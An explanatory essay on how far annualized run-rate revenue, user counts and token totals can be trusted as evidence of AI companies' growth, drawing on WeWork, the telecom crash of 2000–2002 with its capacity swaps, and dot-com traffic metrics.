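# How reliable annualized run-rate figures are as evidence of where the AI industry is heading

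## What an annualized run rate measures

An annualized run rate is a company's revenue over a recent short period, scaled up to a full year. A firm that took in $10 million last month has a run rate of $120 million, though it may never have taken in that much in any twelve months. AI companies mostly report their growth as run rates. Sri Muppidi reported in The Information that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had annualized revenue of $25 billion in early 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just passed $19 billion, about 14 times its figure a year earlier.

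Growth of that kind is the main reason for quoting a run rate. When sales multiply several times within a year, the accounts for the last full year cover a much smaller business than the current one. Investors therefore use run rates to value AI companies, and some forecasters treat rising run rates as a sign of how fast AI itself is advancing. How reliable the figures are for either purpose depends first on what goes into them.

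### One company's sales, counted several ways

Take an invented company that sells transcription software. Its customers pay a monthly subscription, and heavy users pay extra for each hour of audio (usage-based pricing, which means charging for the amount consumed). Subscriptions bring in $40,000 in January and $4,000 more in each month after that, so that they reach $84,000 in December. Usage charges climb from $10,000 to $32,000 over the same months, by $2,000 at a time. In December one customer also pays $24,000 for a one-time installation. On December 31 the owner could truthfully quote any of these:

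| Figure | How the owner gets it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized revenue, December | 84,000 + 32,000 + 24,000 | $140,000 |
| Recognized revenue, fourth quarter | October to December | $354,000 |
| Trailing revenue | January to December | $1,020,000 |
| Annual recurring revenue (ARR) | 84,000 × 12 | $1,008,000 |
| Run rate from the quarter | 354,000 × 4 | $1,416,000 |
| Run rate from December | 140,000 × 12 | $1,680,000 |

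Recognized revenue is the revenue a company reports in its financial statements for a given period. Accounting rules require the company to count it as the service is delivered, so a customer who pays $12,000 in December for a year of transcription adds $1,000 a month to recognized revenue. Trailing revenue is the total recognized revenue of the most recent twelve months, updated monthly. At the end of December, it equals the calendar year's total.

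Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force. It excludes the installation, which is a one-time sale, and usage charges, which customers have not promised to repeat. Many AI companies, however, call any run rate "ARR", even if it includes usage. In this example, that would raise the reported figure from $1,008,000 to $1,680,000 with no additional sales.

In January, subscriptions bring in $88,000 and usage $34,000, both records. Trailing revenue rises to $1,092,000, but the run rate falls from $1,680,000 to $1,464,000 because December's revenue included the installation and January's does not.

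(There is also a choice to make before any multiplication. For a sale through a partner, gross revenue counts everything the customer pays, while net revenue counts only the seller's share.)

### The arithmetic of steady growth

Suppose now that revenue grows smoothly. Let R be today's run rate and g the growth factor, the number by which revenue multiplies in a year, so that g = 3 means that it triples. Count time t in years from today. The annual pace of sales at time t is then R·gᵗ, which gives R today, R/g a year ago and R·g a year from now. Revenue over any stretch is the area under that curve, and integrating over one year in each direction gives:

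Past year's revenue = R(1 − 1/g) / ln g

Next year's revenue = R(g − 1) / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For g = 3, ln g is about 1.10, so the past year's revenue is 0.667R/1.10, or 0.61R, and the next year's is 2R/1.10, or 1.82R. A company whose revenue has grown steadily at a rate that triples it each year, and that quotes a run rate of $100 million, has sold about $61 million in the past twelve months and will sell about $182 million in the next twelve if that growth continues.

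| Growth factor g | Past year's revenue | Next year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39R | 3.91R |
| 3 | 0.61R | 1.82R |
| 2 | 0.72R | 1.44R |
| 0.5 (sales halve each year) | 1.44R | 0.72R |

While sales are growing, a run rate overstates the past year's sales and understates the next year's, and faster growth widens both gaps. In a long, steady decline, it understates the past year and overstates the next. A run rate is least reliable at a peak, when it overstates both. For example, if a company's sales tripled over the past year and will halve over the next, a company with a run rate of R sold 0.61R in the past year and will sell 0.72R in the next. R alone can't show that sales have peaked, because a company whose sales were about to triple again would report the same figure.

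The two early-2026 figures show how much g matters. OpenAI's run rate of $25 billion was about a third larger than Anthropic's $19 billion. But if each company had grown smoothly at the reported factor, OpenAI would have sold about $13.5 billion over the preceding twelve months, about twice Anthropic's $6.7 billion. The spread is far wider for future sales. Over the next twelve months, Anthropic would have sold about $94 billion if it had grown 14-fold again, and about $35 billion if it had only tripled. Both projections start from the same run rate, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from g.

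### The length of the sample

Companies annualize revenue from different periods. The usual choices are one day times 365, 28 days times 13, one calendar month times 12 and one quarter times 4. OpenAI multiplies revenue from a recent four-week period by 13, according to The Information, which cited a person with direct knowledge of the company's finances. Anthropic does the same for usage-based sales and adds its monthly subscription income times 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted in Willison (2026).

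A long sample lags behind a fast-growing business, because its earlier weeks come from a time when sales were lower. A short one magnifies accidents. The same growth curve as above shows by how much:

| Sample | $1 million of one-off revenue adds | Shortfall from today's pace, g = 3 | Shortfall, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day × 365 | $365 million | under 1% | under 1% |
| 28 days × 13 | $13 million | 4% | 9% |
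| 1 month × 12 | $12 million | 4% | 9% |
| 1 quarter × 4 | $4 million | 13% | 24% |

Daily figures have another weakness, since most businesses earn unevenly through the week. For example, a seller of office software might take in $1.2 million each weekday and $0.5 million each weekend day, which averages $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. Multiplying Wednesday's revenue by 365 would give $438 million, while multiplying Sunday's would give $183 million.

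Four weeks contain every weekday exactly four times, so a run rate based on four weeks of revenue isn't distorted by an uneven mix of weekdays. Multiplying by 13 covers 364 days, only one day short of a year. Calendar months vary more in length. If revenue is constant at $1 million a day, multiplying by 12 gives $336 million for a 28-day February and $372 million for March, an apparent increase of 11% without any growth in daily revenue.

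None of these samples adjusts for seasonal changes in sales. If a shop makes a fifth of its yearly sales in December, its December run rate will be 2.4 times its actual annual sales. Only a full twelve months of sales evens out the seasons, but that total is trailing revenue, which has the lag that run rates are meant to avoid. A company that can choose when to announce its run rate can also wait for a good month without misstating anything.

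### WeWork before its share offering

The accounts of WeWork, which rented out shared offices, can be used to test the arithmetic on a company from before the AI boom. In August 2019 its parent, The We Company, filed an S-1, the registration statement a company submits before first selling shares to the public in the United States. In it, WeWork defined run-rate revenue as the last month's revenue under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), multiplied by 12. This figure was $1.1 billion at the end of 2017, $1.8 billion in mid-2018, $2.4 billion at the end of 2018 and $3.3 billion in June 2019.

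Nick Wingfield pointed out in The Information that recognized revenue for 2018 was $1.8 billion, one-quarter less than the year-end run rate. He reported that proponents think run rates help outsiders grasp the potential of young, fast-growing businesses, while critics say they can make a business seem larger than it is or will ever become.

The growth formula accounts for most of the difference. The run rate R grew by a factor of about 2.2, from $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion, which by the formula puts the past year's revenue at about $1.7 billion. The remaining $0.1 billion comes largely from the timing of the growth. Smooth growth would have put the mid-year run rate near $1.6 billion, but WeWork was already at $1.8 billion, so it took in more during the year than it would have with smooth growth. Applying the formula to each half of the year separately gives about $1.75 billion. The $2.4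 billion was thus consistent with the accounts, and the gap that looked suspicious is roughly what we should expect from a business growing that fast.

WeWork's $2.4 billion run rate underestimated its revenue over the following months. Fortune (2019) reported revenue of $1.5 billion for the first half of 2019, more than three-fifths of the run rate in half a year. Judged on sales alone, the critics were therefore wrong in their second charge, that the business would never grow into its run rate. But the run rate excluded costs. WeWork lost $1.6 billion in 2018 and more than $690 million in the first half of 2019, and it withdrew its share offering at the end of September.

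The filing also contains an example of the one-off problem. In March 2019 The We Company booked $39.5 million of reimbursements for its Creator Awards, a series of events that had mostly taken place in earlier periods. It excluded this sum from that month's run rate as non-recurring, an adjustment readers know about only from a footnote. Including the sum would have added $474 million to the run rate, equal to about half of its rise between December 2018 and June 2019.

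### What US securities rules require

On August 30, 2019, US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff reviewing WeWork's filing noted the company's "emphasis on a revenue run rate metric." They asked how much of the figure came from month-to-month customers, how much came from longer contracts, and at what rate the short-term customers renewed. WeWork's law firm, Skadden (2019), replied that more than half of the June run rate was contracted revenue due within the next twelve months. The rest, possibly almost half, depended on customers who had not yet committed to stay. The staff were much harsher about another WeWork figure, a profit measure that left out part of the cost of leases. They thought it could mislead and told the company to remove it.

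Five months later the SEC issued general guidance on performance metrics (Federal Register, 2020). It covers "management's discussion and analysis", the part of a filing in which executives explain the results in prose. The SEC would generally expect each metric there to come with a clear definition that includes the method of calculation, the reasons it is useful to investors, and an account of how management uses it. A company that changes its method should consider disclosing the difference, the reasons and the effect on the numbers and, if the change is large, recalculating the earlier figures. It should also consider whether it has effective internal controls over the data. Proskauer's *SEC Issues Guidance on the Use of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020) described the guidance as consistent with earlier staff comments, and the WeWork letter fits that description.

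Much of the SEC's guidance consists of things that a company "should consider". It rests on an older, firmer duty to add any material information needed to keep a metric from being misleading. The SEC's examples of metrics include same-store sales and daily active users but not run rates, although the list is open-ended.

Small choices in the calculation can affect whether a run rate counts as a metric. According to Deloitte's *2.4 Certain Financial or Operating Metrics*, a company that adds items to a GAAP amount or subtracts them creates a "non-GAAP measure", which faces stricter SEC rules, while a figure derived mathematically from a GAAP number can be a metric. One month's GAAP revenue times 12 looks like a metric, but the non-GAAP rules still apply to any non-GAAP measure inside a metric. WeWork subtracted $39.5 million before multiplying to get its March 2019 figure, so that run rate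 arguably fell under both sets of rules, even though the subtraction made it more conservative.

The stricter rules also apply more widely than the 2020 guidance on metrics. One of them, Regulation G, covers every public statement by a registered company, as another of WeWork's law firms, Cravath, Swaine & Moore, noted in the same correspondence as Skadden's letter.

Almost none of this applies to a private company that has registered nothing with the SEC. It does not have to publish accounts or define its run rate, and it can change the method without telling anyone. Anthropic announced its run rates under these conditions until October 26, 2026, when its S-1 disclosed its full finances for the first time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The SEC does not guarantee the contents of a public filing either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*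 (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgment on the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus.

Private companies are still subject to the law against fraud. The SEC charged HeadSpin, a private Silicon Valley technology company, over conduct from 2018 to 2020. In *Remediation Helps Tech Company Avoid Penalties* (2022), the agency alleged that HeadSpin's chief executive had inflated key financial metrics and created fake invoices to push the company's valuation above $1 billion. The alleged methods included raising the value of existing deals and counting uncommitted amounts as ARR, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. HeadSpin acknowledged that its ARR was closer to $10 million than to the $80 million its chief executive had given investors, according to CRN's *SEC Charges Former Tech CEO In Alleged $80M Fraud Scheme*. The board cut the valuation to $300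 million, and the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. However, choosing a flattering month to annualize is far less serious than faking invoices, and private companies have a lot of latitude between the two.

### Present sales, future sales and AI capability

People use run rates to support three quite different claims, and a figure can be sound for one of them and worthless for another.

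The simplest reading of an annualized run rate is that the company is now selling at the stated pace. Recognized revenue for the same weeks settles whether that is true, once the reader knows the run rate's definition, its sample, and how it treats one-off and partner sales. WeWork's figure passes this test.

A forecast based on a run rate can be badly wrong even when all the revenue in the run rate was real, because the formula for next year depends on g, and past growth is only a rough guide to g. Claims about future sales therefore need more evidence. Contracts help, and so do two figures on existing customers, churn and net revenue retention. Churn is the share of customers, or of their revenue, that the company loses in a period. Net revenue retention compares this year's revenue from last year's customers with what those customers paid last year.

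Of the claims drawn from a run rate, the one about AI capability has the least direct support from the calculation. Revenue may rise because a model can do work that earlier models could not, but also because the company hired more salespeople or obtained enough computing chips to serve customers it had been turning away. Revenue can also fall while capability improves, if competition pushes prices down. A run rate can even grow severalfold with no change in the product. WeWork's tripled from $1.1 billion at the end of 2017 to $3.3 billion in June 2019, and nearly all of that growth came from adding desks. Its capacity grew from 214,000 workstations to 604,000, while the run rate per workstation rose only from about $5,100 to about $5,500.

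## Internet traffic and the telecom crash of 2000–2002

In the late 1990s many American telecom companies based their forecasts on the belief that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. It had roughly done so for two years, but growth then slowed to about one doubling a year. The companies laid optical fiber for the faster rate, and their shares collapsed between 2000 and 2002.

Traffic that doubles every 100 days doubles 3.65 times a year, so it grows about 12.6-fold annually (2^3.65). Over three years it grows nearly 2,000-fold, compared with 8-fold if it doubles once a year.

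### Where the 100-day figure came from

Until the end of 1994, the US National Science Foundation funded the main internet backbone, the long-distance lines that join local networks, and there were good records of its traffic. The backbone carried 16.3 terabytes in December 1994. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, a 1998 paper by Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs, estimates that US backbones carried about 1,500 terabytes in December 1996. Traffic had grown 92-fold, doubling about every 110 days, so the 100-day figure was close to correct for 1995 and 1996. Millions of people were getting internet access for the first time, and new web browsers encouraged the use of pictures, which take up far more capacity than text.

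The 100-day doubling figure became famous in April 1998, after the burst of growth had ended. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* listed it among signs of the internet's growth: "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days." Six pages later, the department credited the estimate to UUNET, the internet arm of the phone company WorldCom. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, traced the department's reference to a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed the figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. Inktomi's data ended in 1996. The Associated Press then reported the figure as something "the government said" and did not mention UUNET in its opening sentence.

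(The same list in the Commerce report contains an early run rate. Cisco booked just over $100 million of internet sales in 1996 and was selling at "a $3.2 billion annual rate" by the end of 1997. Comparing a full year's sales with a year-end pace makes growth look faster than it was.)

UUNET's original claim is still in dispute. In a second post, Odlyzko wrote that UUNET's executives had been talking only about their own network, and mostly about its capacity, meaning what the lines could carry. Jessica Yu (2010), in *off-topic*, a reply in the same discussion, remembered a statement about UUNET's measured traffic over a limited period. Yu thought it unfair to accuse someone of misleading the public because a forecast from real statistics had failed. On either account, the original claim was narrower than the one that circulated. By the end of 2000, according to Odlyzko, O'Dell was writing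 that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew 8-fold.

By then executives were using the rapid rate to argue for more fiber. Discussing the third quarter of 2000 with financial analysts, James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, cited a doubling every three or four months as proof that the supply of fiber in the United States could not meet demand within the next few years. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months, or grown 16-fold a year, from the end of 1994, each of 500 million users would have been drawing about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most users had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits a second and were online for less than an hour a day.

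### How Coffman and Odlyzko estimated real traffic

After 1994, private carriers ran the backbones and released little information about them, so Coffman and Odlyzko estimated total traffic at the end of 1997 in several ways. The country had about 20 million home accounts, each online for about 25 hours a month and downloading about 5,000 bits a second while connected. That comes to roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes did, so the total had to be at least 2,000 terabytes a month.

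Traffic through the public exchange points, where networks hand data to one another, implied a higher total. About 1,200 terabytes a month passed through them. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that half of all backbone traffic stayed within its provider's network and that 40% of the rest crossed private links. That left 30% for the public points, which implies a total of about 4,000 terabytes a month. Figures from the carrier MCI allowed a third estimate. MCI reported 170 terabytes a week and probably carried 20% to 30% of all backbone traffic, which implies a total of between 2,500 and 3,700 terabytes a month.

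The assumed shares are the weak part of this estimate. If the share held steady, an error in the 30% would change the total but not the growth rate, which would match the growth of about 100% a year at the exchange points. The share may have fallen, since the carriers' capacity had grown faster than exchange-point traffic. But capacity had risen only about fivefold in 18 months, so even if traffic had kept up with it, traffic would have about tripled each year, far less than a 12.6-fold increase.

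Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, extended the estimates to the end of 2000. The right-hand column below starts from their range for 1997 and applies the 100-day rate:

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000–50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 390,000–630,000 |
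| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 4.9 million–7.9 million |

The ranges are wide, but the columns differ by about 200-fold by the end. Other researchers got higher growth rates than Coffman and Odlyzko. The consulting firm RHK thought that traffic was tripling each year, and the network pioneer Larry Roberts put growth at fourfold in early 2001. The Caslon guide to networks lists Roberts's figure alongside Vint Cerf's guess of 80% to 100% a year. None of these estimates supported the 100-day figure.

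The mistaken belief about traffic growth lasted so long partly because the people with the data kept it private. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, noted in 2001 that the true growth rate had taken five years to emerge, and then only through sales of hardware and bandwidth. But one useful clue was public by early 1998, when John Sidgmore, WorldCom's chief operating officer, told an interviewer that internet revenue was about doubling each year and that the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing 10-fold. Coffman and Odlyzko pointed out that UUNET had not cut its prices nearly enough to explain the difference. Revenue growth turned out to be a much better guide to traffic growth than the bandwidth figure.

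### How carriers sold capacity to each other

Revenue figures could mislead too, once carriers had more fiber capacity than they could sell. Qwest had built a network across the United States, and Global Crossing was building one around the world. Both sold "indefeasible rights of use" (IRUs), which are irrevocable rights to a set amount of capacity for a fixed term, often 20 years or more. By 2001, many carriers would buy an IRU from Global Crossing only if Global Crossing bought about as much from them.

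Suppose that two carriers sell each other 20-year IRUs for $100 million each:

1. They sign separate contracts and pay each other $100 million. Neither has any more cash than before.
2. A carrier that treats its IRU as a completed sale books $100 million of revenue at once.
3. It records the capacity it bought as an asset and spreads the cost over 20 years, at $5 million a year. The first year's accounts therefore show $100 million of revenue against $5 million of cost for the purchase, plus the cost of the capacity it gave up.
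4. The next quarter starts from zero. The carrier needs another swap of the same size to stay level, and a bigger one to show growth.

Qwest booked its revenue up front in this way. Global Crossing spread the $100 million over the term in its official accounts, but it also gave analysts its own measure, "Cash Revenue", which included the full payment in the quarter it arrived.

*Testimony Concerning Telecommunications Accounting Issues* (Morrissey, 2002), given to Congress on behalf of the SEC, set out the narrow conditions under which a carrier could count a swap as revenue. The carrier had to receive capacity unlike the capacity it gave up, use it rather than resell it in the same line of business, and be able to establish the fair value of both. Timothy Lucas of the accounting standards board compared exchanging similar capacity to "trading a blue truck for a red truck." To book the revenue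 at once, the carrier also had to transfer specific, identifiable assets. Members of Congress presented evidence that Qwest had kept its accountants unaware of side agreements letting buyers change their routes later (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Capacity Swaps by Global Crossing and Qwest*, 2002). If buyers could change their routes, Qwest had not sold specific assets and could not book the revenue at once.

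The effect on Global Crossing's growth was large. An SEC order of April 2005 against the company gives the amounts for the first half of 2001:

| Global Crossing, 2001 | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Reported Cash Revenue | $1,613 million | $1,620 million |
| Reciprocal sales within it | $375 million | $516 million |
| Cash Revenue without them | $1,238 million | $1,104 million |

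The reported figure was flat, but excluding the swaps, it fell by 11% in three months. Annualizing the second quarter would have given a run rate of $6.5 billion with the swaps and $4.4 billion without them.

In a letter quoted in Channel Futures' *Tricks of the Trade*, Global Crossing's executives maintained that the transactions were lawful and fully disclosed. Their claim had some merit, since the company had published the $375 million figure. The SEC objected to what the company left out, chiefly that the sales depended on the purchases and that it probably could not sustain those sales. The company and three executives settled without admitting or denying the findings. Global Crossing had gone bankrupt in January 2002. The chairman of the House subcommittee said that investors had lost $54 billion and that nearly 10,000 jobs had been lost.

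The SEC alleged fraud at Qwest. In July 1999 the company had announced that revenue from data and internet services was up 100% on the year before. According to the SEC's *Complaint*, one-off sales made up 96% of that revenue, and without them it had fallen by 92%. Two years later Qwest was still making up revenue shortfalls at the end of each quarter. In the last three days of June 2001 it signed IRU deals that added $397 million of immediate revenue, and it exactly met Wall Street's estimate for the quarter.

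In July 2002 Qwest admitted that it had wrongly recognized $1.16 billion of capacity revenue from 1999 to 2001. That September it reversed $950 million of revenue from swaps in 2000 and 2001, though the two sums overlapped (The Register, 2002). The SEC eventually alleged that Qwest had fraudulently recognized over $3.8 billion of revenue from several kinds of transaction. Qwest paid a $250 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, 2004). Its market value had fallen from $91 billion in July 2000 to $1.9 billion in August 2002.

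These two companies traded at least $100 million of capacity with each other in 2001, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported, and both also had other swap partners.

### Loans from equipment makers

Makers of network equipment supported their sales by lending to customers. If a manufacturer lends a new carrier $100 million to buy switches, it can book $100 million of revenue on delivery, as long as it expects repayment, and record the loan as an asset. If the carrier fails two years later, the manufacturer writes off the loan, but by then investors have already taken the sale as evidence of demand. In 1998 Lucent, then the leading American maker of telephone equipment, agreed to lend the young wireless carrier Winstar up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001.

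Qwest had similar arrangements. According to InternetNews' *SEC Opens Informal Inquiry into Qwest*, the SEC was looking at equipment Qwest had sold to companies it had invested in or bought internet services from.

Vendor lending isn't fraud, and it can be sensible when a sound customer is short of cash. It does weaken revenue as evidence, because the seller is supplying part of the demand. It also ties the seller's fortunes to the customer's, so that both fail on the same mistaken forecast. (AI companies and their suppliers now have financing links of their own.)

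### Traffic kept growing

Internet traffic kept growing while telecom shares crashed. Coffman and Odlyzko found that it was still about doubling each year in mid-2001, and it continued to grow, though more slowly, for the rest of the decade. Investors who had bet on the internet's growth were right that it would grow, but they lost their money because it grew more slowly than they expected.

Technical progress made their error worse. By 1999 each strand of Qwest's fiber could carry 256 times as much as when the company installed it, because the equipment at its ends had improved. Since 256 is eight doublings, traffic that doubled every 100 days would have used up the gain in a little over two years. At the real rate of one doubling a year, it would have taken eight years, so the existing cables could handle years of growth. Several competitors were laying more cable anyway. Prices fell steeply,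 and Coffman and Odlyzko attributed the crash to investors' realizing that the capacity in place and under construction far exceeded demand.

The gain in capacity per fiber strand was a major engineering achievement, but it helped ruin the companies that sold capacity. Revenue lagged well behind technical progress, so it was a poor measure of that progress in this case.

### How far the parallel with AI holds

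Anthropic's run rate grew about 14-fold in the year to early 2026. It doubled every 96 days on average, slightly faster than the rate UUNET made famous. Like the traffic burst of 1995–96, this growth can be real and still be no basis for a three-year forecast. Odlyzko's kind of arithmetic shows why, since three more years of 14-fold annual growth would take the run rate from $19 billion to about $52 trillion, more than the annual output of the United States. Growth has to slow, but the past rate can't be used to predict when.

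AI investors have better evidence in one respect, because a run rate measures money from customers, whereas the 100-day claim measured bytes, which are a poor guide to revenue. At the end of 2000, American cell phone networks carried about 1,500 terabytes a month, less than a tenth of internet traffic, but their revenue was about twice that of internet connections. Revenue is still a better measure than traffic, but the swaps are a reason to ask who the paying customers are and whether the seller is also paying them.

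A common objection to comparing AI with telecom is that AI chips are in heavy use, while much of the fiber lay dark, with no equipment attached to send light through it. This difference is real and supports AI companies' present sales figures, but I would be wary of carrying it further. An investor in 1998 could reasonably have said that telecom capacity was in heavy use too. Capacity was so short that year that a carrier could wait close to a year for a high-speed private line, yet a glut came about two years later.

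Heavy use of existing lines was also a poor guide to unmet demand. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. In a press release, it cited brisk use of the new line as evidence of suppressed demand. Coffman and Odlyzko found from daily records that traffic had risen by less than a third. Weekday use fell from nearly 60% of capacity to about 35%. Heavy use of AI chips likewise shows that customers want today's capacity at today's prices, which are zero for some users, but not how many more chips they would fill or what they would pay. If better software or newer chips let each machine do many times more work, as new equipment did for fiber, supply could overtake demand even while demand kept growing.

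If that happened, chip owners would benefit less from waiting than fiber owners did. Fiber lasts for decades, so a carrier that bought unused strands cheaply after the crash could wait for traffic to catch up. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones arrive, so buyers who relied on a forecast that was right about the direction but three years early would be left with obsolete chips.

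## User and token counts, from dot-com websites to ChatGPT

While telecom companies were overestimating internet traffic, investors in consumer websites were relying on a related measure, the number of visitors to each site. Most of these companies lost money and some had hardly any revenue, so visitor counts seemed the best available sign of future sales. AI companies now publish similar counts of how many people use a product and how many tokens it handles (a token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, on average about three-quarters of an English word). Researchers tested whether the dot-com companies' traffic figures held information that their accounts lacked.

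### What web traffic explained in 1999 and 2000

In *The eyeballs have it*, Trueman, Wong and Zhang (2000) tested whether website usage helped explain internet companies' share prices beyond what their accounts could explain. They found no significant link between share prices and net income, the profit left after all costs. Higher gross profit, which deducts only the direct cost of what a company sells, was associated with higher share prices. In most of their tests, visitor numbers and page views explained some of the variation in prices that the accounts did not.

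Demers and Lev (2000), in *A Rude Awakening*, ran a similar test across the crash of spring 2000, when an index of internet shares fell by about 45% in three months. They followed 84 listed companies that depended on visitors, including Amazon and the health site drkoop.com. They condensed traffic statistics into three scores: reach (how many people visit), stickiness (how long they stay and how many pages they view) and loyalty (how often they come back). Then, using 118 observations for each year, they estimated how much each score added to a company's market value divided by its latest quarterly revenue, holding spending and cash reserves constant.

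Dividing those ratios by four converts them to multiples of a run rate. An extra point of reach, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with a multiple 6.9 higher in 1999 and 5.5 higher in 2000. For stickiness, the difference fell from 9.7 to 3.5. Loyalty had no clear effect in this version of the model, which explained about a third of the variation in each year.

Demers and Lev concluded that traffic still mattered after the crash, contrary to some analysts' claims, and kept that conclusion in the published article, also called *A Rude Awakening* (2001). The evidence for it is weaker than it looks because their data for 2000 combine share prices from February 28, before the crash, with prices from May 31. In a version of the model that also included business alliances, the premium for reach was 12.5 times the run rate in February alone and 9.4 times for the two dates together, so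 investors were probably paying much less for visitors by May. Talmor and Jorion (2001), in *Value relevance of financial and non-financial information in emerging industries*, also found that the link between traffic and market value weakened over 24 months, though it remained important.

Even a strong link would show only what investors believed. In October 1999 Excite paid $780 million for the greeting-card site Bluemountainarts.com, which had 9.2 million monthly visitors and almost no revenue, according to the University of Washington's *Stock study finds that for Internet firms popularity pays* (2000). That was about $85 a visitor. In 2005, when advertisers were eager to spend online, buyers paid an average of about $38 a visitor, according to CNN Money (2005). Visitors did turn out to be worth something, and CNN Money thought that people who had built audiences cheaply looked farsighted,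 but Excite had paid too much.

Wong, Trueman and Zhang (2001) tested whether traffic predicted revenue. For 1998 to 2000, adding estimates of traffic growth improved forecasts based on past revenue alone, but generally did not improve professional analysts' forecasts. Revenue nearly always exceeded the analysts' forecasts, but shareholders who had paid for much more growth than that still lost money.

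### What counts as a ChatGPT user

A weekly active user is someone who uses a service at least once in seven days, so a person who asks ChatGPT one question in a week counts as much as one who works with it all week. OpenAI's total combines free, paid, business and education accounts, according to Newsio's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025).

The total also counts some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites OpenAI's own admission, in its research, that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can create duplicates. Someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in may appear as two users. If duplicates inflated the total by a steady proportion, the growth rate would still be correct, as with Coffman and Odlyzko's traffic estimates.

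Salon.com once recorded 3.7 million users in a month, twice as many as the ratings firm Media Metrix found, according to E-Commerce Times' *Not All Page Views Are Created Equal*.

OpenAI announces its user count irregularly, usually when it passes a round number. The first two figures below come from Willison (2024), and those for March and August 2025 come from Newsio. The next two come from WERSM's *ChatGPT hits 800 million weekly active users* and eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026).

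| Date | Announced users | Average added per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | about 10 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million | about 40 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million | about 40 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | about 50 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | about 20 million |
| July 2026 | 1 billion | about 20 million |
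| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | about 100 million |

The last two rows may not be comparable. In July OpenAI wrote that its models reached "more than one billion active users", but the passage quoted in CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* doesn't give a period. The September figure of more than 1.2 billion, from Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), was explicitly weekly. If both figures are weekly, ChatGPT gained as many users in two months as in the ten months before. That is possible, but a broader definition of a user would produce the same jump. According to Sacra, an OpenAI executive repeated the 1.2 billion figure on November 2. Growth may have stopped by then, or the count may just not have reached the next round number.

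OpenAI's user growth was slow in the first half of 2026. The Information reported that the company had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was about seven months late. Yet its run rate in early 2026 was nearly four times that of a year earlier, so the user count was a poor proxy for revenue.

### How many pay, and how much they use it

In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers, or nearly 6% of its weekly users. In early December it reported over 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Comparing the two figures probably overstates the growth, because February's left out more than 9 million paying business users, whom the December total probably includes. With business users counted in both months, the paying share still rose substantially, from about 6.6% to 8.3%, as the number of payers grew by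 about 70% and the number of weekly users by a third.

About 1.1 billion people a week therefore use ChatGPT without paying. They add to OpenAI's revenue only through the advertising it has begun to sell.

The best evidence on how much people use ChatGPT comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), a study done for OpenAI that covers consumer plans. In July 2025 about 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. Daily messages had grown almost sixfold in the year to June 2025, from 451 million to 2.6 billion. Since the number of users had grown a little more than fourfold, the average user was sending perhaps 40% more. Most of the growth was in messages unrelated to work, whose share of the total rose from 53% to 73%.

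Chatterji and colleagues also grouped users by when they had signed up. In every group, messages per active user rose over time. This alone doesn't prove that people stay, because the average also rises when light users leave. The total number of messages from the earliest users is a better sign, because it falls when people leave. It dipped in 2023, began to grow again in late 2024 and was at a record by mid-2025. The remaining users had more than made up for any who left, but the total doesn't show how many left. It is also weak direct evidence about churn among subscribers, since a person can stop paying and keep using the free version.

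### Why tokens can multiply without new users

Google's monthly token totals have grown much faster than any user count. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2025 that Google was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. The total passed 980 trillion that July and 1.3 quadrillion in October. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue only about 12% higher in the first quarter of 2025 than a year before. Token totals can grow much faster than revenue because they cover Google's own products as well as its sales to developers, and many of those products are free. For example, someone who searches for a recipe and gets an AI summary without asking for one adds to the count.

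OpenAI's published figure is narrower, covering only the API, which developers pay by usage to build OpenAI's models into their own software. In October 2025 the API handled 6 billion tokens a minute, according to WERSM, or about 260 trillion in a 30-day month. The software vendor Panto gives 15 billion a minute for early 2026. If that is right, API token use grew 2.5-fold in about the time that ChatGPT's weekly users grew by an eighth.

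New developers may account for some of this growth, but existing customers can also use far more tokens per request because reasoning models and agents have spread. Reasoning models write long intermediate steps before they answer, so a 200-word reply may follow several thousand words of working that the user never reads. Agents are programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, such as searching files, editing them and running tests.

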